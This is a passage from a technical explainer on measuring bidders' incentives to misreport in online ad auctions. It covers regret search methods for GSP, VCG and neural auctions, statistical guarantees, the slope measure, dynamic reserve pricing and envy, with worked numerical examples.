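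Failing such a test doesn't reveal the cause. In procurement, people usually suspect that firms have agreed in advance who will win. An advertiser might fail because it has a budget or an average target, is a value maximizer, or is still learning. Passing doesn't prove that firms are competing, either. Kawai and Nakabayashi report a case in which firms' bids began to pass a test for bid-rigging after an intervention, but they found evidence that the firms were still colluding and hiding it.

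### Reporting regret over a range of values

An error of 25% in a bidder's value can change its regret completely, so it is better to report regret over a range of values than at a single estimate. The table shows this range for bidder A, who bids 6 under GSP against rivals who bid 8 and 4. The central estimate of A's value is 10, based on the Bing finding that advertisers bid about 60% of their value.

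| Assumed value of a click | Reason for trying it | Slot won by an honest bid | Regret on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Recorded bid treated as honest | Second, at 4 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 25% below the central estimate | Second, at 4 | 0 |
| Just over 8 | Lowest value that wins the first slot | First, at 8 | approaches 0.28 |
| 10 | Central estimate | First, at 8 | 0.22 |
| 12.5 | 25% above the central estimate | First, at 8 | 0.145 |
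| 17.3 | Highest value consistent with no shortfall | First, at 8 | 0 |

Regret is zero at both ends of this range and highest in between, so checking only the lowest and highest values would show no regret. The analyst should also try values just above and below each critical price, where an honest bid would start to win a different slot.

The range should reflect what the analyst knows about the bidder. Bidders sometimes bid more than an item is worth to them, so the recorded bid is not a safe lower end. Low-value players did this in the experiment, and a value maximizer can gain by doing it under VCG. If the platform runs the advertiser's automated bidder, it may be able to record the value the software calculated before adjusting the bid, which would be better evidence than any estimate from the bids.

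Calculating regret on value also requires a range for m. In the VCG example with rivals bidding 10 and 4, B's regret on value is 42.9% if m is between 5.8 and 10. If m is below 5.8, B can't afford the first slot, and if m is above 10, B wins that slot by bidding truthfully, so its regret is zero in both cases.

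## Searching for the most profitable misreport

After estimating the honest bid, the analyst looks for the misreport that would gain the bidder the most over it. In many auctions, the analyst needs to check only a few of the countless possible bids.

### Checking every slot

Suppose each bidder makes a single bid and the rivals' ranking scores stay fixed. As a bidder raises its bid, its slot changes only when its score passes a rival's score. If the bidder's score is its bid times a quality score q, the threshold for passing a rival with score s is a bid of s/q. In the A, B, C auction, A's thresholds are 4 and 8, so A has only three possible outcomes: no slot, the second slot and the first slot.

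Under GSP and VCG, the price of a slot doesn't depend on the winner's own bid, so it is enough to test one bid from each interval. Under GSP, bids of 2, 6 and 9 give A surpluses of 0, 0.42 and 0.20, so no bid can give A more than 0.42. In a first-price auction, the best bid in each interval is just above its lower end. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) proves that a bidder's utility under GSP is constant between thresholds, and that in a first-price auction for one item it jumps only at the highest rival bid.

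The number of rivals hardly affects the size of the search. On a page with three slots and 30 candidate ads, only the three highest rival scores create thresholds, so there are at most four outcomes to compare for each bidder.

Expected regret requires one misreport for many auctions, so the analyst has to combine the thresholds from all of them. In the earlier example with two GSP auctions, A's rivals bid 8 and 4 in one and 9 and 8 in the other. The thresholds are 4, 8 and 9:

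| A's bid | Surplus in first auction | Surplus in second auction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 4 and 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Between 8 and 9 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Above 9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A's honest bid of 10 falls in the last row, and the best row beats that row by the 0.06 calculated earlier. A million auctions with three slots have up to three million thresholds. A computer can sort them once, then go through them in order and update the average at each one.

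### What a grid can miss

The usual alternative is a grid, a fixed list of multipliers that the analyst applies to the honest bid. Suppose the multipliers are 0.02 apart and B's honest bid is 8. In the first-price auction, a multiplier of 0.50 gives a bid of 4, which ties with C. The next multiplier, 0.52, gives a bid of 4.16, which cuts B's payment by 48%, short of the true limit of 50%.

That error is small, but a grid can also miss a gain completely. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with a first-price auction for one item. A bidder with a value of 1 must choose one bid for four auctions from a grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the highest rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bidder could earn an average surplus of almost 0.3, and the best bid on the grid earns 0.25. If the rival bids instead all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, a bid just over 0.85 wins every auction for an average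 surplus of almost 0.15, but no bid on the grid earns any surplus, because 0.75 always loses and 1 equals the bidder's value. The error therefore depends on both the spacing of the grid and how tightly the rivals' bids cluster.

The range of the grid matters too. Multipliers from 0.8 to 1.2, for example, would miss B's gain under VCG.

Calculating the thresholds directly avoids both problems, but the ranking score may be too complicated for that. If the score always rises with the bid, the analyst can find each threshold by repeated halving. The analyst starts with two bids that win different slots, reruns the auction at their midpoint, and keeps the half in which the slot changes. Ten reruns narrow a gap of 0.16 to less than 0.0002.

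Halving is unreliable when a higher bid can win a worse slot, as can happen in Deep GSP, because an ad might then win a slot only in a narrow range between two tested bids that don't win it. Deep GSP's price can also vary within a slot, so testing one bid per slot is not enough. Thresholds may move if the changed bid affects the rivals' scores, and they may not exist if the auction allocates slots at random. In these cases, a reasonable compromise is to test a fine grid of bids and use halving wherever neighbouring bids give different outcomes, but this can't guarantee finding the most profitable bid.

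### Bids on many items

Grid search becomes impractical when a bidder names a separate price for each of many items. With 1,000 possible bids per item, there are a million combinations for two items and 10³⁰ for ten.

Researchers who train neural networks to run such auctions use gradient search instead. RegretNet, the network that Dütting and colleagues introduced, takes everybody's bids on every item and calculates each bidder's payment and its probability of getting each item. To look for a misreport by one bidder, the search goes through these steps:

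1. Choose random bids for that bidder and leave the rivals' bids alone.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the bidder's surplus would respond to a slight increase in each of its bids.
3. Move the bids a short way in the direction that raises the surplus fastest, b ← b + γ∇u(b), where γ sets the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times.
5. Do all of this from L random starting points and keep the best result.

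Gradient search works only if the surplus changes smoothly with the bids, as it does in RegretNet. In an ordinary GSP auction, the surplus is flat between thresholds. The gradient is zero at A's honest bid of 10, so a search starting there would never move, although a bid of 6 would raise A's surplus by 0.22.

Even in a smooth auction, the search climbs whichever hill it starts on, which may not be the highest. It can also run out of steps before it reaches the top, or step over a narrow peak. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, examined how much this matters for RegretNet and three later neural auctions. The four had reported their regret using very different settings:

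| Auction | Step size γ | Starting points L | Steps R |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| ALGnet | 0.001 | 300 | 300 |
| RegretFormer | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| CITransNet | 0.001 | 100 | 200 |

You and colleagues then tested three of the auctions with each other's settings. They left out CITransNet because it uses a different distribution of values. There were three bidders and ten items, and every value was a random number between 0 and 1. The search found these average regrets:

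| Auction | RegretNet's settings | ALGnet's settings | RegretFormer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

RegretFormer's measured regret was 28 times as high under ALGnet's settings as under its own. The number of starting points can't fully explain this, because RegretNet's settings use more starting points and more steps than ALGnet's but found a regret of only 0.01059. The remaining difference is the step size, which is 100 times smaller in ALGnet's settings. But ALGnet's settings found only a quarter of RegretNet's known regret, probably because 300 steps that small cover little distance.

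No single setting was best for every auction. If the calculation involves no random noise, the true regret is at least as large as the gain from any misreport the search finds, because the bidder could have made that misreport. The analyst can then safely run several settings and keep the highest result.

Running the search for more steps finds more profitable misreports, but with diminishing returns. With 300 starting points, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 2,000 raised ALGnet's measured regret 33-fold, from 0.00014 to 0.00467. The running time rose from 0.6 to 13.9 hours. Measured regret had already reached 0.00463 after 1,000 steps, which took 6.3 hours. With five bidders, 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps, the search took 216.9 hours, or about nine days.

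A result that stops rising is encouraging, but all the starting points may have missed the same narrow peak.

### Changing one item at a time

You and colleagues also propose a much cheaper check. For each item j, they try 1,000 bids on that item while the bidder stays honest about the others, and record the largest gain, rᵢⱼ. Since these misreports are all available to the bidder, its full regret rᵢ satisfies

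rᵢ ≥ max over j of rᵢⱼ.

With ten items, searching over changes to a single bid takes 10,000 trials per bidder, instead of 10³⁰ for every combination of bids. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, this search gave a lower bound of 0.00217 on the gain from misreporting. The search with ALGnet's own settings had found only 0.00156, so it missed gains available from changing a single bid.

Item-wise regret (You et al.) is the sum of the gains rᵢⱼ over all the items. It is a rough estimate of the true regret and not a bound, because it can be too high or too low. If a bidder can gain 1 by misreporting on either of two items, but still gains only 1 by misreporting on both, the sum is 2 and the true regret is 1. If the auction instead gives a discount of 1 only when both bids are low, lowering one bid alone gains nothing, so the sum is 0 and the true regret is 1. The sum can never exceed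 the true regret times the number of items, but it can fall short of the true regret by any amount.

For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the sum was 0.00628, compared with about 0.0047 from a long gradient search.

The single-item results are more useful as starting points. You and colleagues start one gradient search from the best bids for each item combined, and one from each single-item misreport. For auctions that are harder to search, they also start from random variations on the combined bids and on the honest bids, and from some completely random bids. With two bidders and two items, where they could try every combination on the grid, this method found a regret of 0.00071 and the exhaustive search found 0.00072. With five bidders and ten items, it took 1.19 hours to match the result of the nine-day search.

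They then measured all four auctions again. With three bidders and ten items, RegretNet's regret stayed at 0.00162, ALGnet's tripled to 0.00473, and CITransNet's rose from 0.00024 to 0.00482. RegretFormer's rose to 0.36580, about 71 times the regret measured with its own settings and more than twice the 0.14402 from the earlier test.

This casts doubt on RegretFormer's main advantage, its higher revenue. Its average revenue was 6.18, compared with about 5.55 for RegretNet and ALGnet, but that calculation assumes honest bids. If bidders can gain so much by misreporting, the seller can't count on the extra revenue.

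### Proving that no better misreport exists

A gradient search gives only a lower bound on the most a bidder could gain by misreporting, however good its starting points are. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) calculates the exact maximum for small neural auctions.

The method relies on each unit in the network outputting either its input or zero. For any pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a set of linear equations, so the best bids are easy to find. An integer program (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) represents each unit's state as 0 or 1. The solver searches the patterns and discards groups of them once it proves that none beats the best misreport found so far. When no patterns remain, the best misreport found is the most profitable one possible.

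To make this possible, Curry and colleagues replaced RegretNet's smooth output functions with piecewise-linear ones. RegretNet also sets each payment as a fraction of the bidder's reported value for what it wins, so an honest bidder never pays more than that value. But this multiplies two quantities that both depend on the bids, which makes the program harder to solve. In one version, they dropped the guarantee and penalized overcharging during training instead. That version still overcharged at about 5% of the test points, always by less than 0.01.

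On average, 1,000 steps of gradient search found only about 60–80% of the true, certified regret. This comparison is approximate because Curry and colleagues used different random samples for the two averages.

Certification is slow. With two bidders and three items, certifying one bidder's regret for one set of values took an average of 161 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 sets would take nearly 19 days. Adding items slows certification sharply because there are more bids to search over. Adding rivals doesn't have this effect because their bids stay fixed.

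### What a sample of auctions can guarantee

A certificate covers one set of values, but a platform usually wants to know about auctions it hasn't sampled. Balcan and colleagues give a guarantee of this sort for expected regret at the worst true value. The analyst takes N samples of the rivals' bids and a grid of possible values. For every pair of a true value and a misreport on the grid, the analyst calculates the average gain over the samples, then takes the largest of these averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true maximum is no more than this figure plus

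ε = 4Lw + 8k/N + 2√((2d/N) · ln(eN/d)) + 2√((1/2N) · ln(2n/δ)).

The first two terms account for gains that the grid search could miss. Every possible value lies within w of a grid point, and L is the steepest slope of the utility between jumps. k is the largest number of samples in which the utility jumps within w of any single bid, so it is large when rivals' bids cluster. The last two terms account for sampling error. They depend on the number of bidders n and on the pseudo-dimension d, a measure of how many different patterns the utility functions can produce. For a first-price auction with one item, L is 1 and d is 2.

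Suppose two bidders compete in such an auction, and the rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The analyst has a million samples and sets w = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. Counting the rival's bids shows that no interval of width 0.002 contains more than 2,200 of them, so k = 2,200. Then

ε = 0.004 + 0.0176 + 0.0150 + 0.0030 ≈ 0.040.

A bidder with a value of 1 does best by bidding about 0.5, which wins half the time and gains about 0.25 on average. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the true expected regret is at most about 0.29.

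An exact search removes the first two terms. It is possible in this auction because the gain from any misreport is largest for a bidder with the highest possible value, and the best misreport is just above one of the rival's bids, so only those points need checking. The remaining sampling terms total 0.018 with a million samples. With 10,000, they would total 0.153, which is too large to confirm that a regret is small. The guarantee has to hold for every value and misreport at once, whatever the distribution of bids, so the actual error is usually much smaller.

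For GSP, Balcan and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, but they leave some constants unspecified, so an analyst can't calculate a margin as simply as here.

The guarantee also assumes that the samples are independent of one another and that bidders' values are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful for advertising logs, where the same advertisers return all day and often want the same users. Balcan and colleagues also published a guarantee for correlated values, but retracted it after Pieroth and Sandholm found an error. The proof did not account for a bidder's ability to choose a different misreport for each possible value.

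*Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (Pieroth and Sandholm, 2024) provides a replacement. It groups samples in which the bidder has similar values and adds an error term for how much the rivals' bids differ within each group. The method also allows for bidders who don't bid honestly. However, it measures how much a bidder could improve on its current bidding strategy, which equals regret only if that strategy is honest.

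None of these guarantees covers the average ex-post regret that neural auction papers usually report. Dütting and colleagues give a sampling guarantee for that average, but Pieroth and Sandholm point out that it requires the exact regret in each sampled auction, which gradient search doesn't provide. Certification provides the exact regret, but only for small networks.

### Errors in opposite directions

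An incomplete search understates regret. Noise can do the opposite, because the misreport with the highest measured gain has often just been lucky.

Suppose an auction allocates slots partly at random, and no misreport would change B's average surplus. B's true regret is then zero. The analyst runs the auction 25 times for each misreport. If B's surplus varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10, each average has a standard error of 0.10 / √25 = 0.02. With independent and roughly normal errors, the best misreport would appear to gain the following amounts on average:

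| Misreports tested | Average apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0 |

A more thorough search makes this error worse. Extra runs reduce it, but only slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many.

Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest of several unbiased averages is, on average, at least as high as the true maximum, and usually higher. In one simulation of 1,000 ads, each with a true click rate of 50% and each shown to 100 visitors, the highest measured click rate was on average more than 15 percentage points too high.

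The remedy is to choose the misreport using one set of data and measure its gain using another. A misreport that looked profitable in the first set only by chance has no advantage in the second. In B's case, the measured gain would average zero, which is the true gain. To use all the data, the analyst can split it in half, choose a misreport on each half, measure its gain on the other half, and average the two results.

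This method tends to understate regret, because the analyst sometimes chooses the wrong misreport. Suppose one misreport truly gains 0.10 and another gains nothing. If noise leads the analyst to choose the worse one 20% of the time, the average estimate is 0.08. Van Hasselt found cases where this error was larger than the one the method was meant to fix, and suggests estimating regret both with and without the method. If the two estimates are close, both are more likely to be accurate.

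For expected regret, the analyst should choose the misreport on some auctions and measure its gain on others. For ex-post regret, the misreport can differ between auctions, so the analyst has to choose it on some random runs of an auction and measure its gain on other runs of the same auction. If the replay involves no randomness, ex-post regret needs no split, because its definition includes choosing the misreport with hindsight.

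Estimates from separate data can be negative for some bidders, although true regret can't be. Replacing these negative estimates with zero before averaging over bidders brings back the upward bias, because it reduces downward errors but leaves upward errors unchanged.

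## Faster measures that avoid the search

Searching for the best misreport in a learned auction can take days and may still miss it. Some quicker measures need only one to three runs of each auction. They reveal less than regret does, and each can show no problem even when a bidder could gain a lot by misreporting.

### The slope measure

*A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* introduced a measure that uses very small changes to bids. It grew out of a statistical test for advertisers in *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019). The analyst multiplies all of a bidder's bids by 1 + α and then by 1 − α, where α might be 1%. For each changed bid b, the analyst calculates the surplus as if b were the bidder's true value:

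û(b) = b · x(b) − P(b),

where x(b) is the click rate of the slot that b wins and P(b) is the payment per page view. The score is

S = (E[û((1 + α)v)] − E[û((1 − α)v)]) / (2α · E[v · x(v)]),

in the limit as α shrinks to zero. E is the average over auctions, so the denominator is 2α times the average value the bidder wins with honest bids.

In the auction between A, B and C, A values a click at 10 and its rivals bid 8 and 4. With α = 1%, the denominator is 0.02 × 10 × 0.10 = 0.02.

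| Pricing rule | û at a bid of 9.9 | û at a bid of 10.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1 |
| GSP | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Average of VCG price and own bid | 0.235 | 0.245 | 0.5 |
| First-price | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every truthful auction scores 1. By Myerson's formula, an honest bidder's surplus in such an auction is û(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz, the area under the click-rate curve. Moving from (1 − α)v to (1 + α)v adds a strip of width 2αv and height about x(v), so the numerator approaches the denominator as α shrinks.

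A first-price auction scores 0 because a winner who pays its own bid has û = 0 whatever it bids. Another auction might rank ads as a truthful auction does but charge κ times the winner's bid plus (1 − κ) times the truthful price. Its û is (1 − κ) times the truthful û, so it scores 1 − κ. The table uses κ = 1/2.

The score S also measures how much a bidder would gain by slightly changing all its bids. Raising the bid and the assumed value together by 1% changes û by S percent of the value won. The clicks being worth more adds 1 percent, so the change in the bid alone adds S − 1 percent. If S is 0.8, a bidder who lowers all its bids by 1% gains about 0.2% of the value it wins. If S is above 1, the bidder would gain by raising all its bids slightly.

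Deng proves that the score cannot exceed 1 if overbidding never benefits the bidder, and cannot be negative if an honest bidder's surplus never falls as the bidder's value for the item rises.

The results for truthful auctions and for mixtures hold for any distribution of values, so they still apply when the logged bids are shaded. A first-price auction still scores 0 when its bidders have already shaded their bids well, whereas replaying the auction as if those bids were honest shows almost no regret. For other auctions, including GSP, the score depends on the distribution of bids.

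### What small changes can miss

GSP's score of 1 in the table is misleading because A could gain 0.22 by bidding 6. Bids of 9.9 and 10.1 both win the first slot at a price of 8, so testing them doesn't show what A could gain by taking the cheaper slot below.

The score does better when it averages over many values. Suppose A's value varies evenly between 0 and 12 while the rivals still bid 8 and 4. As A's bid passes 8, its price doubles from 4 to 8 and û drops from 0.28 to 0. This lowers the score to

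1 − (0.28 × 8/12) / 0.473 = 0.61,

where 0.473 is the average value A wins. With α = 1%, the changed bids fall on opposite sides of 8 in only about 1.3% of auctions, and these account for the whole shortfall. A small sample could easily contain too few of them. A larger α would catch more, but it would also move the estimate further from the limit in the definition.

The score also doesn't indicate how far a bidder should shade its bid. Suppose a bidder with a value of 10 competes for one item in a first-price auction. If its rival always bids 9, it can save almost 10% of its payment, and if its rival always bids 1, it can save almost 90%. The score is 0 in both cases. Deng therefore recommends the measure to sellers who want to understand their own auctions, not to buyers choosing a bid.

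An untruthful auction can score exactly 1 if the gains from raising and lowering bids cancel out in the score. Suppose a bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12, it needs a bid of 8 to win a single item, and a winning bid b costs 0.1b + 6.7. A bidder with a value of 10 pays 7.7 if honest but could pay about 7.5 by bidding just over 8. A bidder with a value of 7.8 loses if honest but would gain about 0.3 by making the same bid. The score falls by 0.1 because the payment rises with the bid, and it rises by 0.1 because a bid of 8 costs only 7.5.

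A score other than 1 shows that an auction isn't truthful, but an untruthful auction can also score 1. Limiting the gain from every possible misreport therefore still requires measuring regret. *EGA-V2* (2025) describes a system that generates the sequence of ads to show, with an auction trained to keep ex-post regret at zero.

Zhang and colleagues used the slope measure to test Deep GSP on Taobao's logs and found scores close to 1. This is evidence that their approximate prices were good. However, they tested only pages with one slot, so the result does not show whether a bidder could gain by dropping to a cheaper slot, which is GSP's main weakness.

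### Soft floors

Some ad exchanges have allegedly used soft floors, which add a second, higher minimum price to the ordinary reserve price. A bid below the higher floor can still win, but the floor affects what the winner pays.

Suppose the floors are 4 and 8. In both versions, a winner who bids above 8 pays the larger of 8 and the next-highest bid. A winner who bids between 4 and 8 pays its own bid in the first-price version, but pays the larger of 4 and the next-highest bid in the second-price version.

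Deng derives a score for each version. The first-price version's score is the share of the total value won that comes from bidders with values above the high floor. Raising that floor can therefore only lower the score. The second-price version behaves less predictably, because the price jumps at the high floor. With no rivals, a bidder with a value of 8.1 pays 8 if honest and 4 if it bids 7.9. The score depends on how many bidders have values close to that jump, as Deng's formulas show when there are no rivals:

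| Bidders' values, spread evenly | First-price soft floor | Second-price soft floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 5 to 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.53 | −1 |

The negative score arises because an honest bidder's surplus falls from nearly 4 to zero as its value passes 8. A seller can adjust incentives fairly reliably with a first-price soft floor, but with a second-price soft floor, a small shift in bidders' values could change the incentives completely.

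### Effects on later auctions

A second-price auction for one item is truthful on its own, but not if the seller uses today's bids to set tomorrow's reserve price. Regret for a single auction misses this. Deng extends the slope measure by scaling only today's bids, assuming honest bids from then on, and adding the effect on later surplus. With two periods, the dynamic score is

D = S + γ · (E[u₂ after bids of (1 + α)v] − E[u₂ after bids of (1 − α)v]) / (2α · E[v · x(v)]).

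Here u₂ is the bidder's surplus in the second period, and γ is the weight it gives to that period.

Suppose a bidder has no rivals, its values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and γ is 1. On the first day there is no reserve price, so the bidder wins every auction, with an average value of 5. On the second day, the seller sets the reserve price at the median of the first day's bids, which is 5 if the bidder is honest. If the bidder raises its first-day bids by 1%, the reserve price becomes 5.05. The bidder then pays 0.05 more in about half of the second day's auctions, an average loss of 0.025 per auction. That is half of 1% of the average value won on the first day, so D = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

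This example also shows how much larger the gain from the best misreport can be. The bidder could bid almost nothing on the first day, still win everything, and face a reserve price near zero on the second. Its average surplus on the second day would rise from 1.25 to nearly 5.

Deng tested both scores on more than five million auction records from three days on Google's ad exchange. The bids were real, but Deng simulated the auction rules, so the results don't describe the exchange's own auctions. The simulated seller set a separate reserve price for each combination of buyer, publisher and device type. Deng changed bids by 1% and weighted the average toward bidders that won more often.

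Without dynamic reserve prices, mixtures of first- and second-price auctions with weight κ on the first-price auction scored almost exactly 1 − κ, as the theory predicts. When the seller set revenue-maximizing reserve prices from the previous day's bids, the dynamic score of a second-price auction fell from 1.0 to 0.8, the same drop that mixing in a first-price auction with a weight of 0.2 would have caused. Setting the reserve price at the 20th percentile of earlier bids lowered the score less than setting it at the 80th, and the revenue-maximizing price lowered it most.

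That order didn't hold for every auction. In a first-price soft floor auction with the high floor at ten times the low one, the 20th percentile gave the lowest dynamic score. When Deng raised and lowered the revenue-maximizing reserve prices by 25% and 50%, the score was lowest at the original prices, even though the proof of that result assumes no competing bids.

### How revenue and incentives trade off

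Deng, Lahaie and colleagues (2021), in *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*, explain why the reserve prices that earn the most also do the most damage. They consider second-price auctions with no reserve price in the first period, and any policy under which scaling a bidder's bids scales its later reserve price equally. If the bids have the same distribution in both periods, the dynamic score is

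D = 1 − R/W,

where R is the average revenue the seller earns when the reserve price sets the payment, and W is the average value the bidder won in the first period. In the example above, the bidder pays 5 half the time, so R is 2.5, W is 5 and D is 0.5.

For these policies, any increase in R lowers the score proportionally. To do better, Deng and colleagues let the seller choose at random among several percentiles of earlier bids, with probabilities that depend on the revenue each would have earned. A higher bid still raises every possible reserve price, but it can also make the lower ones more likely.

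The probability of choosing a percentile with revenue w is proportional to exp(ρ · (w^λ − 1)/λ), where ρ controls how strongly the seller favours revenue. At λ = 0, the expression becomes w^ρ. Suppose there are two possible reserve prices, the higher one earns 2 and the lower one earns 1, and ρ = 2. If the bidder raises all its bids by 10%, both revenues rise by 10%, and the odds of facing the higher reserve price change as follows:

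| λ | Odds with honest bids | Odds after raising bids by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 9.0 to 1 |
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| −1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Setting λ = 1 gives a standard method from research on data privacy. With this setting, raising bids makes the high reserve price more likely, which strengthens the incentive to bid low. With λ = −1, the change in the odds partly offsets that incentive. The ranking of the two settings reverses if the lower reserve price earns more, so no single λ is best for every distribution of values.

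Deng and colleagues tested the policies on more than 100,000 auction records for one bidder and one publisher at a major ad exchange. When they left out the competing bids, lower values of λ gave better scores at every level of revenue. With λ = −1, the score barely fell at first as revenue rose. Results on the next day's data were very similar. When they included competing bids, lower values of λ still gave better scores, and scores were higher overall because the reserve price mattered less.

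The exchange ran first-price auctions, so the recorded bids were probably below the bidder's true values. Deng and colleagues treated them as values anyway, arguing that shading every bid by the same factor preserves the shape of the distribution. The score also covers only small changes in bids, which is a more serious limitation. A policy that removes the gain from shading by 1% may still leave a gain from shading by 50%, so a seller considering such a policy should also search for larger misreports.

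### Envy

Envy compares what a bidder got with what the other bidders got, at the prices they paid. Suppose a bidder with value v bids honestly and wins slot k. If β(j) is the click rate of slot j and Pⱼ is what its winner pays per page view, the bidder's envy is

max over j of [β(j) · v − Pⱼ] − [β(k) · v − Pₖ].

Under GSP, A gets a surplus of 0.20 from the first slot. B's slot at B's price of 4 would give A (10 − 4) × 0.07 = 0.42, so A's envy is 0.22. This equals A's regret, and the analyst calculated it without changing any bids.

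Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give conditions under which envy bounds or equals regret. The auction must rank bidders by bid alone and calculate each payment as a weighted sum of the bids, with fixed, nonnegative weights. No winner may pay more than its bid. If a winner's own bid also has zero weight in its payment, envy is at least as large as regret.

The proof has two cases, moving down and moving up. If A drops to the second slot, C's bid sets its price, so A pays what B was paying. If B instead moves up to the first slot, A's bid now counts toward the price. B would pay 10 per click under GSP, although A was paying only 8. Envy is calculated from the current price, so it can overstate the gain from moving up but never understate it.

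Envy equals regret if two more conditions hold. All bids must differ, because a bidder may be unable to get a slot held by someone with an identical bid. Each slot must also cost enough more than the one below:

Pⱼ − Pⱼ₊₁ ≥ (β(j) − β(j + 1)) · bⱼ₊₁,

where bⱼ₊₁ is the bid of the winner of slot j + 1. This makes the extra clicks in a higher slot too expensive for any honest bidder below to want them. GSP and VCG both satisfy the condition, and so does any mixture of the two. In a longer version of the paper, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also prove that envy is at least as large as regret for a modified GSP auction in which some kinds of ad lose clicks faster than others in lower slots.

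### When envy and regret disagree

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give two examples in which envy fails as a measure of regret. In one, two bidders in a first-price auction value the item at $10 and $8 and bid those amounts. The winner could save almost $2 by bidding just over $8, but it has no envy because the only other outcome to compare with its own is the loser's, who gets nothing and pays nothing.

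In the other example, two bidders each bid $3 for one item, but the seller has set a reserve price of $1 for the first and $5 for the second. The first wins and pays $1. The second would gain $2 if it could buy the item for $1, so its envy is $2. But no bid would let it buy for less than $5, so its regret is zero.

Under first-price rules with several slots, an honest bidder's envy never exceeds its regret. A gets no surplus from the first slot and would get (10 − 8) × 0.07 = 0.14 from the second slot at B's price, so its envy is 0.14. But A could win that slot by bidding just over 4, so its regret is close to (10 − 4) × 0.07 = 0.42. The longer version of the paper reports that envy was an upper bound on regret in a first-price simulation with about a million real bids. This result contradicts the paper's definitions, and the published version omits the test.

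Quality scores cause a similar problem. Suppose A has a quality score of 2 and B has a score of 1, and the ad below B has a ranking score of 4. B pays 4 per click, but A would pay only 2 in the same slot. Calculating envy with B's price would understate A's gain, so the analyst should use the price A would pay.

The analyst must also measure a bidder's envy in an outcome where that bidder bid honestly. Suppose A actually bid 6. The log then shows A in the second slot with a surplus of 0.42, and B in the first slot at 6 per click. B's outcome would give A a surplus of only 0.40, so A appears to have no envy. Rerunning the auction with A's bid at 10 gives the true figure of 0.22. If every recorded bid was honest, the logged outcome is enough for all the bidders. Otherwise, the analyst has to rerun the auction separately for each bidder.

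Envy is exact mainly in auctions where a full search already takes little compute, so the compute it saves matters most for platforms that run huge numbers of auctions. Envy would save much more compute in complicated auctions, but the proofs that it is exact don't cover them.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues therefore tested whether envy could help predict regret outside those conditions. They simulated auctions with five slots and three types of ad, whose clicks fell at different rates down the page. The auction filled each slot in turn with the ad worth most there, which doesn't always give the best overall arrangement. They trained three kinds of model on 100,000 examples, using either the bidder's envy of each slot or the bidder's value and price for each slot. The table gives the share of the variation in regret that each model explained.

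| Model | Using values and prices | Using envy |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 55.9% | 78.4% |
| Boosted regression trees | 46.8% | 84.4% |
| Neural network | 77.1% | 86.2% |

Envy is a combination of values and prices, so it probably helps mainly because the model doesn't have to learn that combination. The predictions could help a platform choose which auctions to search fully, but they are too rough to replace the search.

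The paper also links envy to the value an auction loses by putting ads in the wrong slots. The lost value is at most four times total envy if the best arrangement would be worth at least eight times the actual one. Few working auctions are likely to be that inefficient, so the guarantee has little practical use.

### Distance from a truthful auction

Another approach compares bidders' surpluses with those in a truthful auction that allocates the items the same way. Lubin and Parkes, in *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions*, studied exchanges where people buy and sell bundles of goods. VCG is truthful there but pays out more than it collects, so an exchange needs another payment rule.

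They calculate every trader's surplus under honest reports, as a share of the total surplus in the market. If H* is the distribution of these shares under VCG and H is the distribution under the rule being tested, the distance is

∫ H*(π) · log(H*(π) / H(π)) dπ,

which is zero when the distributions are identical. The payment rules differ in how they divide the available surplus. The Threshold rule makes the largest regret as small as possible. The Small rule gives traders their full VCG surplus, starting with those due the least, until the money runs out. The Two Triangle rule divides half the surplus by the Threshold rule and the rest by the Small rule.

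Lubin and Parkes then estimated how far traders would shade their reports in equilibrium in three simulated markets, assuming that all traders in a market shade by the same percentage:

| Payment rule | Distance from VCG | Largest regret, as a share of total surplus | Shading in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.045 | 0.353 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Threshold | 0.047 | 0.102 | 10.7–28.7% |
| Two Triangle | 0.074 | 0.192 | 0.1–0.6% |

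The Threshold rule has the smallest maximum regret, but traders shade far more under it than under the other two. It leaves many traders with something to gain from misreporting, and a failed misreport costs them relatively little. Under the Small rule, most traders have nothing to gain, and the few who could gain risk losing a profitable trade. Ex-post regret ignores this risk because it is calculated with hindsight.

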